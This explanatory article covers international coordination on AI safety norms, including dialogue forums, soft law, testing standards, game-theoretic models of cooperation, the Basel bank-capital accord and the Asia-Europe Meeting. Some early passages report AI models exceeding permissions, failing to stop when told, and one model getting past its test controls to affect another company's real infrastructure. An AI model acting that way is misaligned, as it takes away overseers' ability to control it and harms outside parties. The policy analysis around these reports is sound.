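# International coordination on AI safety norms through dialogue between groups of states and between AI companies

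## Who takes part in the talks and what they try to agree

In international coordination on AI safety norms, governments, regional organisations, technical agencies and AI companies try to agree how developers should test advanced AI, what they should report about it and when they should hold it back. Most of this work takes place in dialogue forums, which are recurring meetings whose members issue statements, work plans or shared methods but cannot bind one another. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November.

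The parties to these talks are often blocs, which are groups of states, regulators or companies that share some common position. Talks between blocs are older than modern AI. For example, European and Asian governments have met since 1996 in the Asia-Europe Meeting, an interregional forum (where groups of states from two world regions hold talks).

### The models and the risks

The talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that develops them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is called a frontier lab. Models drop out of this class as better ones appear, so negotiators have to decide which models to cover. They can go by compute, the processing power used in training, or by capability, what a model is able to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses capability. A Beijing writing group produced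 the study with contributors from Chinese companies and from universities in several countries. It sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute, counts agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) as part of the frontier, and leaves out military uses.

Parties that adopt a definition based on capability must first agree on tests, because they need test results to apply it. If the definition uses a compute threshold instead, an official can check a model's training record against it before anyone has used the model.

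Three risks come up repeatedly: misuse, loss of human control, and accidents that cross borders. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance through fraud, a cyberattack or work on a weapon. Since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded messaging campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior officials. Loss of human control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The World Internet Conference group notes that testers using simulated operating systems and databases have seen some models exceed their permissions or fail to comply when told to stop. An accident crosses borders when a failure in one place damages systems elsewhere. In 2026 an OpenAI model got past its controls during testing and affected the real infrastructure of another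 company, Hugging Face. Anthropic reported three incidents in which badly configured test environments let its models reach external systems.

There is much more evidence about misuse than about loss of control, for which the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The figures on misuse still need careful interpretation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It collects them from media reports, so some of the rise may reflect greater press attention.

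A country's or company's precautions may not protect it, because safeguards apply only to a particular model and its operator. Even if a government persuades every lab on its territory to train models to refuse questions about making pathogens, a resident can still download a foreign model that answers them, if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, most models from Chinese labs have published weights. Developers can also copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. US labs warn that foreign rivals could use distillation to build models without the original's guardrails. The labs have a commercial interest in that warning, since the same copying undercuts their prices, but the technical point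 does not depend on their motives. The victim of an attack may not even use AI, and Hugging Face could not have prevented the incident by testing its own models more carefully.

A lab that spends weeks on safety tests delays only its own products, while some of the benefit goes to people who never buy them. Each lab therefore has some reason to want its rivals to test too.

### From a shared expectation to a binding rule

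Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release is one practice the parties can agree on. Evaluators might check whether the model can help an untrained person produce a pathogen, or whether it can break into a computer network. They often add red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the system. The World Internet Conference group recommends both testing and red teaming before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with danger thresholds set in advance.

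A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how a class of actors should behave. Pre-release testing is a norm if labs and governments expect every frontier lab to do it and object when one doesn't. A good sign of a norm is that a lab that skips the tests feels it has to explain why. Testing alone isn't evidence of a norm, because a lab may test only because its own engineers find the results useful.

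Soft law consists of written commitments that carry no legal penalty when broken. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, frontier developers made joint commitments on safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. According to a news agency's summary, *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (Report, 2026), they agreed to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, bring in outside auditors and consult regularly on common standards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so a signatory that dropped its monitoring might damage its reputation but would owe no fine under the accord.

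A standard is a written specification precise enough for someone to check whether it has been met. In the testing example, it would list the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets and the score that counts as dangerous. Two evaluators who followed it when testing the same model should get comparable results. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, thinks policymakers lack this groundwork. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), she compares this to regulating road safety without crash tests, agreed speed limits or a common definition of a car.

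A binding rule is one that a legislature or regulator can enforce. In the example, a lab that released an untested model would face a penalty. The EU has gone furthest towards such rules with its AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. No US federal law or regulation covered large language models in late 2025, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how different countries' AI rules could fit together. The White House accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

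Faveri and colleagues treat standards as a form of soft law, alongside certifications, codes of conduct and principles. They are right about legal force, since nobody has to follow a standard until a law or contract refers to it. When judging the talks, it helps to consider precision separately from legal force. A promise to "assess risks" is non-binding and vague. A testing protocol can also be non-binding, yet exact enough for an outsider to catch a lab that departs from it. A statute can threaten heavy fines and still leave everyone unsure what a sufficient test would be. Negotiators who cannot agree on penalties may still make considerable progress on precision. Having many standards does not help with this. The same researchers cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describe firms that do not know which ones to follow.

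### Four kinds of talks

Regional groups talk to other regional groups. In May 2025 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) met with China in Kuala Lumpur. They agreed to develop a joint framework for data security and shared skills programmes, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. A partnership between the EU and the Smart Africa Alliance also combines secure networks with data governance. Neither example concerns dangerous capabilities in frontier models, so these talks have so far contributed little directly to the testing question.

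Governments also hold one-to-one talks, most importantly between the United States and China. Before a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described an incident channel, an agreed line for warning the other side of a serious AI incident. Track-two dialogues often run alongside such official talks, bringing together scientists, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments. ITU credits these dialogues with informing later official negotiations.

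AI safety institutes, the government technical bodies that test advanced AI models, hold their own talks, though several no longer have "safety" in their names. In April 2024 the US and British institutes signed the first formal partnership between two institutes and pledged to run joint red-team exercises and share test data. A wider network of institutes has since run joint tests. In the long run, institutes could aim for mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test or certificate as its own, so that a lab need not repeat the work in every country.

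AI companies also coordinate with their competitors. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and the first three have used it to share information about attempts to copy their models. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan by the same three companies for a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the body through which US securities brokers police their own industry. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA can discipline brokers because US law requires them to belong to such a body and a federal agency supervises it, but an authority that the companies set up alone would have only the powers its members chose to give it.

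| Kind of talks | Example | Members | Typical output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional group with regional group | ASEAN–GCC–China summit | Southeast Asian and Gulf states, with China | Joint statement; plans for shared frameworks and training | None; political commitment |
| Government with government | US–China AI dialogue | Two national governments | Separate statements; incident channel; exchange of testing practices | None so far; political commitment |
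| Regulators' institutes with each other | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government testing bodies from several countries | Joint tests; agreed evaluation practices | None; each country keeps its own rules |
| Company with company | Frontier Model Forum | Frontier labs, with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as founders | Shared information about threats | None; membership is voluntary |

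Some talks mix these groups. The White House accord was between a government and six companies, and governments, companies and researchers all attended the UN dialogue in Geneva.

### What would count as success

Because the talks have so little legal force, they have to work by other means. For any forum, whether dialogue changes what is discussed is a separate question from whether it changes what parties do.

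Agenda-setting means getting an issue, and a particular description of it, taken up for discussion or decision. A researcher can check whether a forum has done this by comparing agendas and official texts from before and after it met. If the phrase "pre-release testing" first appears in one delegation's proposal, then in the joint statement, and later in other members' national strategies, the forum probably helped spread the idea to them. The evidence is stronger if countries that did not attend do not adopt the phrase at the same time.

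A government can change its language about AI safety without changing what it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in May 2026 it removed "safety" from the name of the related industry consortium. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the centre is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. Someone who looked only at the names would see a retreat from safety and could miss the continued testing.

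To judge whether talks have changed conduct, we have to look at what labs and governments do, such as whether a regulator adopts a test, a lab postpones a release because of a result, or an outside evaluator gets early access it did not have before. The World Internet Conference group looked for arrangements of this sort in 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026. Fourteen had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, aligning standards and sharing evaluation protocols. Only seven had them for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. More countries had joined the talks than had set up the practical arrangements the talks are meant to produce. The figures don't show whether the seven set up theirs because of the talks.

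That is the hardest part of the second question, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened anyway. A lab that starts testing after a summit may be responding to it, but it may equally be worried about lawsuits, preparing for EU law or reassuring corporate customers. Researchers can compare members of a forum with similar non-members, or look for times when only one influence changes.

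In autumn 2026, the US government asked US labs not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. By 11 October, the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. British testers' access evidently depended on the US government's permission, despite what the two countries' institutes had pledged to each other in 2024. The reversal suggests that talks between governments can change conduct quickly, though this rests on a newspaper account, and neither the White House nor the labs had commented when The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* appeared.

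Evidence this direct is rare, partly because few people collect it. In July 2026, Partnership on AI announced a public record of responsible AI practices, with access due in spring 2027, but it will draw on what organisations choose to document about themselves. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for an international body to set containment standards for cyber-capable models and keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). If the registry became public, as they propose, outsiders could begin to compare labs' promises with what happens.

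## When talking changes what parties do

Talks help a good deal when all the parties want a common safety test and disagree only about which one to use. They help much less when each party gains by quietly skipping the test, unless the others are likely to find out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why.

### Choosing between two test methods

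Suppose laboratories in Bloc 1 test models for dangerous capabilities with method A, and those in Bloc 2 use method B. If the blocs adopt the same method, both gain, because developers can test once and regulators can compare results. The bloc whose method is chosen gains a little more because it has nothing to change. If the blocs use different methods, neither gains. In the table, Bloc 1's gain comes first in each pair.

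| | Bloc 2 uses A | Bloc 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bloc 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Once both blocs use the same method, neither wants to switch alone, because its gain would fall to 0. An agreement on either method therefore needs no enforcement, although it is hard to reach.

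If the blocs choose without talking, each has to guess what the other will pick. Let p be the probability that Bloc 1 picks A. Bloc 2 then expects 2p from picking A and 3(1 − p) from picking B. If one of these were larger, Bloc 2 would always pick that method, and Bloc 1 could predict it. Bloc 2 is indifferent only when 2p = 3(1 − p), which gives p = 3/5. By the same reasoning, Bloc 2 picks B with probability 3/5. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises and neither can do better by changing its odds. Both blocs pick A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both pick B with the same probability, so they match 48% of the time. Each bloc's expected payoff is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get if it gave way and both used the other bloc's preferred method.

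Deloche (2004), in *Game theory and history of economic thought*, shows that in general, if a player's favourite outcome is worth x and the other shared outcome is worth z, each player insists on its favourite with probability x/(x + z) and has an expected payoff of xz/(x + z). Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, use payoffs of 3 and 1, so players insist three-quarters of the time and match in only 37.5% of cases. Blocs with more at stake in their own methods should fail to match more often.

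The probabilities represent how unsure each side is about the other, not delegations choosing at random. Crawford (2017) notes in *Modeling Strategic Communication* that people in experiments come fairly close to the mixed equilibrium but do slightly better than it. He suggests that some players go for their favourite outcome while others expect this and give way.

### What messages did in the laboratory

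Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared play with and without messages. They paired people repeatedly, at random and anonymously, and paid them in tickets for a lottery with a fixed prize. In one version, one player announced a move before both chose. In another, both players announced moves at the same time, for either one round or three. Players could also stay silent. The announcements were free and non-binding, which economists call cheap talk. Statements from a dialogue forum are cheap talk in much the same way.

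*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports a second set of experiments by the same team. These included a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In Ellingsen and Östling's version, each gets 9 if both go for the stag and 7 if both settle for a hare. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, while the partner with the hare gets 8. Both hunters agree on the best outcome, but going for the stag is risky. It gives a higher score on average only if the chance p that the partner does the same is above 87.5%, because 9p must be greater than 8p + 7(1 − p). Labs would be in this position if each preferred to test thoroughly as long as its rivals did too.

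| Messages before play | Battle of the sexes (1989): players matched | Stag hunt (1992): both chose the stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0% |
| One player speaks | 95% | 53% |
| Both speak, one round | 55% | 91% |
| Both speak, three rounds | 63% | not tried |

The 48% in the table matches the 48% calculated above only by coincidence, because the laboratory game had different payoffs. Deloche notes that players in the laboratory game matched more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) reports a rate of 41% without messages, but nobody disputes the ranking.

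In the battle of the sexes, one player has to give way for the two to match. If only one player speaks, it can name its favourite, and the listener does best to go along. Crawford reports that pairs with one speaker almost always ended up on the speaker's favourite. When both speak at once, each tends to name its own favourite, which brings them no closer to a match. More rounds help because one player may eventually name the other's favourite. The economist Joseph Farrell modelled this by assuming that players act on the first pair of announcements that agree, and guess if none do. With the payoffs of the test-method game, one round of announcements in his model raises the match rate from 48% to about 70%, and no number of rounds raises it above 80%.

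In the stag hunt, neither player has to give way, but each needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. If only one player speaks, that player hears nothing back and so gets no reassurance.

Later stag hunt experiments had more mixed results. Ellingsen and Östling describe one with somewhat different payoffs in which both players chose the stag 52% of the time when one player could send a message, but only 34% when both could. In another experiment, two-way messages produced 70% success in one version of the game and 19% in another. The difference came from the hare's payoff. In the first version, a hare hunter got the same payoff whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. In the second, a hare hunter did better if the partner went for the stag. Crawford reports that players in that version promised to go for the stag just as often, but their promises were far less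 credible. The mathematician Robert Aumann had objected in 1990 that a player who intends to break a promise may still want the other side to believe it.

For two blocs with rival test methods, these results favour having one side propose a draft over having both publish position papers. The drawback is that the side with the draft will probably get its own method. As Charness observes of the one-way signal, the outcome depends on which player gets to speak. Speaking in turn also seems to help when players have private information about themselves. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that people told the truth about their preferences around 80% of the time, and that they earned more when only one of them spoke.

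A neutral chair could make the proposal instead. In an experiment that Crawford describes, players could not talk but heard a public, non-binding suggestion. They coordinated 98% of the time when the suggestion treated them equally, 40% when there was no suggestion, and 16% when it favoured one of them. A secretariat might therefore be more likely to win agreement by proposing a method that borrows from both blocs, provided that method would work.

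All this assumes that both sides need the deal equally. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) found that play changed when one player could take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing. A bloc with a strong alternative to a deal has a similar choice.

### Restraint when each side gains by cheating

Now suppose the two blocs have promised not to do something that would give either of them an advantage, such as releasing models without testing them. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 a round. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one keeps it, that bloc gets 0 and the one that cheats gets 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The promise doesn't change these payoffs, so if the blocs play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

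The analysis changes if the blocs expect to keep dealing with each other. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of gain next round. It is low for a government that expects to lose office soon, or for a lab that thinks the race will be over in a year. Suppose each bloc keeps its word until it notices a breach, then gives up restraint for good. Noticing a breach takes k rounds.

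A bloc that always keeps its word gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A bloc that cheats gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to [4(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 1/3. In the usual notation T is the temptation to cheat (4), R the reward for joint restraint (3), P the payoff when restraint collapses (1) and S what the victim gets (0). The condition is then:

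δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

S drops out, because a bloc deciding whether to cheat never expects to receive it.

If the other side notices cheating after one round (k = 1), restraint holds for any δ of at least 0.33. If it takes three rounds (k = 3), δ must be at least 0.69. A bloc with a δ of 0.6 therefore keeps its promise when k is 1, because 0.6 is more than 1/3, but cheats when k is 3, because 0.6³ = 0.216 is less than 1/3. It cheats in the second case because it has two more rounds to profit before anyone reacts, though it is no less honest and the promise is the same.

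Talk without monitoring therefore does little here unless the parties care a great deal about the future, but talk can help set up monitoring. Negotiators can reduce k by defining what counts as a breach, agreeing what records each lab keeps and deciding who may see them. How much monitoring they need depends on the promise. A lab can hardly hide the release of a model, but outsiders might take months to learn that it skipped a test or used an untested model internally. The calculation also assumes no false alarms. If a bloc could mistake an innocent delay for a breach, a rule of permanently abandoning restraint after any breach would be dangerous, and the parties would want a way to ask questions first.

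People in laboratories cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. Agranov's *Communication in Games* surveys experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games and finds broad agreement that communication raises cooperation, even when players would gain by cheating. Talking face to face works best. Free written messages also help, though the effect is more fragile, and messages that only state an intended move do little or nothing. One explanation is that open conversation lets people reach an informal agreement and reminds them of what they think is fair. On this evidence, a long working meeting should raise cooperation more than an exchange of prepared statements.

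The results may not carry over to AI talks, since the players were individuals with small sums at stake, whereas a delegate's promise can be overruled at home. The experiments on unequal players are even more discouraging. Agranov describes one in which players could pay into a common fund. Face-to-face talk raised contributions when the players differed either in wealth or in how much they gained from the fund, but not when they differed in both, as states and labs do.

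### Who decides which standard wins

In the test-method game, the side that speaks first gains a good deal, so the parties have reason to fight over who that is. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that several possible deals would usually leave every state better off, and that states mostly argue over which one to choose. Many scholars at the time focused instead on how international institutions helped states overcome mistrust and reach such deals. Krasner argued that power determines which deal states choose, in three ways: a strong state can decide who takes part, dictate the rules, including who moves first, and change the payoffs by linking the issue to something else the other side wants.

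Krasner tested this on communications technology. In remote sensing, states with satellites could photograph the ground without anyone's consent, and no agreed rules took hold. But two radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a weak state could cause trouble, and governments did make shared rules for radio frequencies. Those rules changed as the balance of power changed. His account implies that a state with no frontier labs will have little say over testing unless the labs need something from it, such as customers.

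Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) is more specific about which states matter. Drezner defines great powers by the size of their home markets, because foreign companies will usually adapt to a large market's rules to avoid losing access to it. By that definition, he counted the United States and the EU as great powers. If the two agree and smaller states have no strong objection, a common global standard follows. If many smaller states object, the two set the standard in a smaller club and press the others to comply.

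If the great powers disagree, each recruits allies and rival standards result, as happened with genetically modified crops. If smaller states also disagree with the great powers, Drezner expects "sham standards", which governments sign and nobody enforces. A joint statement on AI safety looks much the same whether it leads to a global standard or an empty one, so whether the great powers want the same thing is a better guide to the outcome. China's market is now large enough to make it one of those powers.

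### When talk changes what parties want

Governments often don't know what they want on technical subjects, though Krasner and Drezner assume they do. Peter Haas made this uncertainty the starting point of *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When officials face a problem they don't understand, they turn to these experts to learn what is at stake and which policies might work. Some of the experts take jobs in government. If the same network advises several governments, those governments' positions may converge before formal negotiations begin.

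In the special issue of the journal *International Organization* that he edited, Haas describes how atmospheric scientists helped persuade officials to accept controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue traces American ideas about nuclear arms control, which reached Soviet experts partly through unofficial meetings of scientists.

In the restraint game, persuasion of this kind would change the payoffs, which bargaining over fixed interests cannot do. If experts convinced a government that an untested model could damage its own networks, its payoff from cheating might fall from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 it gets from joint restraint. If both blocs came to see it this way, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, and they would need reassurance more than punishment.

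Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has been persuaded or pressured, because officials tend to give the same speeches either way. A change of position is better evidence of persuasion if it comes before any threat and lasts after any pressure ends. Haas's argument also depends on experts agreeing, and AI researchers are closer to agreement on misuse than on loss of human control.

### The Basel accord on bank capital

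The 1988 Basel accord is a good case for comparing these views. Governments reached it through the Basel Committee, which could only recommend rules for its members to put into force at home. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, had created the committee in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed with unsettled foreign-exchange deals. Scholars have argued ever since the accord about what made it work.

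The subject was bank capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses before depositors suffer. More capital makes a bank safer but makes its lending more expensive. In *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), Ethan Kapstein explained that supervisors want sound banks, but a country that raises its requirements alone puts its own banks at a disadvantage. A government that requires its AI labs to run long safety tests when other governments don't is in much the same position.

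American banks had lent heavily to Latin America, and the debt crisis of 1982 showed how little capital they held. In 1983 Congress told regulators to strengthen capital requirements and to seek similar rules abroad. The United States took the matter to the Basel Committee, whose members discussed a common minimum for several years with little agreement. In January 1987 the Americans and the British announced a joint standard. Because the two countries controlled access to New York and London, the main international financial centres, foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet the standard to do business there.

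The pressure fell mainly on Japan, whose banks had expanded quickly abroad with thinner capital. Japan agreed later that year, after winning a concession that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The committee's final accord, published in July 1988, required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A $100 million company loan counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while the same sum in home mortgages counted at half its value and required $4 million.

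This sequence fits Krasner's account well. The committee had talked for years without result, then reached agreement within 18 months of two members choosing a standard and making others worse off if they refused it. The two members moved first and changed the payoffs, two of his three uses of power. Drezner's account fits a little less well, because the power in this case came from control of financial centres, and Britain had one without an especially large home market.

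Shared expertise also mattered, because supervisors who had met regularly since 1975 could discuss risk-weighted capital without first explaining it to each other. Pressure alone could not have produced the formula. Kapstein's *Between Power and Purpose* (1992), an article in Haas's special issue, gives weight to both the central bankers' common understanding and American and British market power. The experts did much to shape the standard, but the timing suggests that the holdouts accepted it because of pressure.

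Scholars also disagree about what the accord was for. Kapstein argued that governments shared an interest in a stable banking system and needed a common rule to escape the regulator's dilemma. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors's *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) argued instead that American politicians were caught between voters, who wanted tighter control of banks, and bankers, who didn't want to lose business to foreign competitors. In their account, an international standard satisfied both by passing part of the cost to foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. They reasoned that threats against Japan would have been unnecessary if everyone had stood to gain.

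But a threat does not prove that the threatened side lost. In a prisoner's dilemma, every party can gain from joint restraint and still prefer to be the one that escapes it. The evidence on who bore the costs is also mixed. John Wagster, in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), studied share prices around the main announcements and found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained. Oatley and Nabors may still be right about what American politicians intended, but the costs do not seem to have fallen where those politicians wanted.

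The accord had an advantage that AI agreements lack, because banks already kept audited accounts and reported to supervisors on a fixed schedule. A bank that fell below 8% could not expect to hide it for long, so k in the restraint game was small. Even so, banks found ways to meet the ratio without becoming safer. Within each category, the weights did not depend on how risky each borrower was, and some banks sold their safest company loans and kept the riskier ones, which needed no more capital.

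## What research on forums between world regions has found

The Basel Committee worked on one technical subject, and two of its members could keep foreign banks out of markets they needed. Forums between world regions usually cover many more subjects, and their members lack that kind of leverage. Political scientists have studied these forums since the 1990s, and they know the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) best. They broadly agree that ASEM has produced few concrete agreements, but disagree about how much its members gained from talking. This disagreement matters for AI because most AI forums have the same loose design.

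### Types of forum

Dialogue between world regions goes back to 1963, when the EU's forerunner concluded the Yaoundé Convention with a group of African states. Doidge (2019), in *ASEM's First Two Decades*, counts a relationship as interregional only if the states on each side coordinate their positions to some degree. The political scientist Heiner Hänggi sorted these relationships into five types by the kind of party on each side. The pair of essays in *Regionalism and Interregionalism in the ASEM Context* (Yeo and López i Vidal, 2008) lists the types with examples.

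| One side | Other side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regional organisation | Regional organisation | EU–ASEAN dialogue |
| Regional organisation | Looser group of states | ASEM |
| Looser group of states | Looser group of states | Forum for East Asia–Latin America Cooperation |
| States from two or more regions, all in one forum | (no separate sides) | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) |
| Regional organisation or group | Single state | EU–China dialogue |

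Jürgen Rüland, a political scientist at Freiburg who has written on ASEM since the 1990s, considers the last two rows doubtful cases. He prefers to separate talks between two regional organisations from "transregional" forums, where membership is more diffuse and states tend to act individually. Doidge also leaves out APEC, because its members do not coordinate as regional groups before they meet. The practical difference between the types is that a regional organisation has some procedure for agreeing on a position in advance, while a loose group has to improvise one.

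### ASEM from Bangkok to Brussels

Singapore's prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, proposed ASEM in the mid-1990s. North America already had strong links with Europe and, through APEC, with East Asia, but no comparable forum joined Europe and Asia. Few governments were keen at first. The German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, was openly hostile, Japan worried about its close relationship with the United States, and China feared that the Europeans would use the forum to criticise it. Leaders nevertheless met in Bangkok in March 1996. The 15 EU members and ten East Asian states attended, along with the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

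European leaders wanted the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) to be as productive on trade as APEC, whose members had just announced plans for a Pacific free trade area. Officials soon set up meetings of economic ministers, finance ministers and customs chiefs, a business forum, and action plans for trade and investment, but trade liberalisation never followed. Doidge blames this partly on how little the two sides could coordinate and partly on ASEM's informality. Members decide by consensus, their agreements are not binding, and ASEM has no secretariat. A Commission official whom he cites complained that participants in lower-level meetings tended to forget what earlier meetings had covered and went over the same ground. *The Rise and Decline of the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM)* likewise concludes that the first ten years fell short of hopes.

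The main product of an Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) summit is a chair's statement, in which the host sets out what the leaders discussed and support. The statement from the Brussels summit of October 2018 called for a rules-based international order with the United Nations at its core, and for reform of the World Trade Organization. By then ASEM had grown to 53 partners: 51 states, the European Commission and the ASEAN Secretariat. According to Rüland (2019), in *"Multilateralism Light"?*, they account for half of the world's population and 55% of its trade.

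Governments kept joining ASEM although the trade deals had not appeared. New Zealand first hoped for trade liberalisation, but had other reasons by the time it joined in 2010. Its diplomats told Doidge that the greatest benefit might be the chance to meet leaders and officials on the margins of meetings, especially those from smaller countries that New Zealand seldom dealt with. Members evidently find some value in ASEM, but its growth is a weak sign of influence because membership costs little and commits a government to almost nothing. Yeo suggests that officials would rather keep a familiar forum than risk closing it.

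### What such forums are supposed to do

Dosch (2013), in *Inter-Regionalism Revisited*, lists seven functions that Rüland drew from the competing theories: balancing, institution-building, rationalizing, agenda-setting, identity-building, stabilizing and development. Relations between Asia and Europe include an example of each, though some examples are much better than others.

Balancing means using a forum to offset another power's influence. European governments had wanted to observe APEC, but the United States vetoed the idea, according to López i Vidal, and ASEM gave them another way into the region. Dosch finds no sign of military balancing, since Europe did not want to challenge the American role in Asian security. Competition was clearer in trade. From about 2002 the United States, China, Japan and others negotiated trade agreements with ASEAN or its members, and the EU opened its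 own talks in 2007.

The meetings of ministers and officials that followed the Bangkok summit are an example of institution-building, or making contact between governments regular. ASEM covered more and more subjects, but Doidge found that cooperation on them stayed shallow, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of success.

Rationalizing means reducing the work left for global negotiations by having a smaller group deal with part of the disagreement first. Clear cases are scarce. In one modest example, Rüland credits ASEM with helping its Asian members coordinate policy around meetings of the G20, a group of large economies. The EU already had an established way to do this, but the Asian members did not.

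In 2000, after years of lobbying, the EU got human rights onto the agenda of the ASEM summit in Seoul, although Asian governments had long treated the subject as taboo. This is agenda-setting, a function that Rüland defines to include keeping subjects off the agenda. China, for example, made clear that it did not want its maritime disputes in the South China Sea on a summit agenda. A senior European diplomat quoted by Dosch found China increasingly open on political issues, including democracy, as long as nobody mentioned Taiwan, Tibet or the religious movement Falun Gong.

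Identity-building happens when members of a group begin to see themselves as a group. Before the Bangkok summit, the Southeast and Northeast Asian governments had no forum that brought them together. To prepare for the summit, they drafted a joint paper on the future of the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM), with Thailand as coordinator.

Stabilizing means lowering the risk of conflict, and the examples of forums doing this are weak. The Seoul summit issued a declaration supporting peace between the two Koreas, but the Korean leaders had held their own meeting four months earlier. Some scholars thought that ASEM would ease the rivalry between China and Japan by including both, but relations between the two countries worsened from 2004 to 2006, when the Japanese prime minister repeatedly visited a shrine to the war dead.

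Development means the richer side pays to build up the weaker one, and Dosch thinks this has achieved more than all the summits. Between 1996 and 2007 the European Commission spent nearly €100 million on projects to help ASEAN integrate. One project, worth €10.7 million, helped ASEAN adopt internationally compatible technical standards and procedures for checking that products met them. Dosch roughly estimates that the Commission and EU member states together gave ASEAN $33 million a year, when ASEAN's own annual budget was $14 million.

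An independent evaluation concluded that the Commission's aid had contributed significantly to economic integration in Southeast Asia. It also reported that donors were funding between 1,000 and 2,000 separate activities on a single project, a shared system for customs clearance. The EU and the United States each promoted designs that suited their own exporters, and coordination was poor. Aid can therefore spread standards, but different donors may spread incompatible ones. Most of the Commission's aid went through the EU's relationship with ASEAN, so little of the result can be attributed to ASEM.

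### Preparing decisions for global bodies

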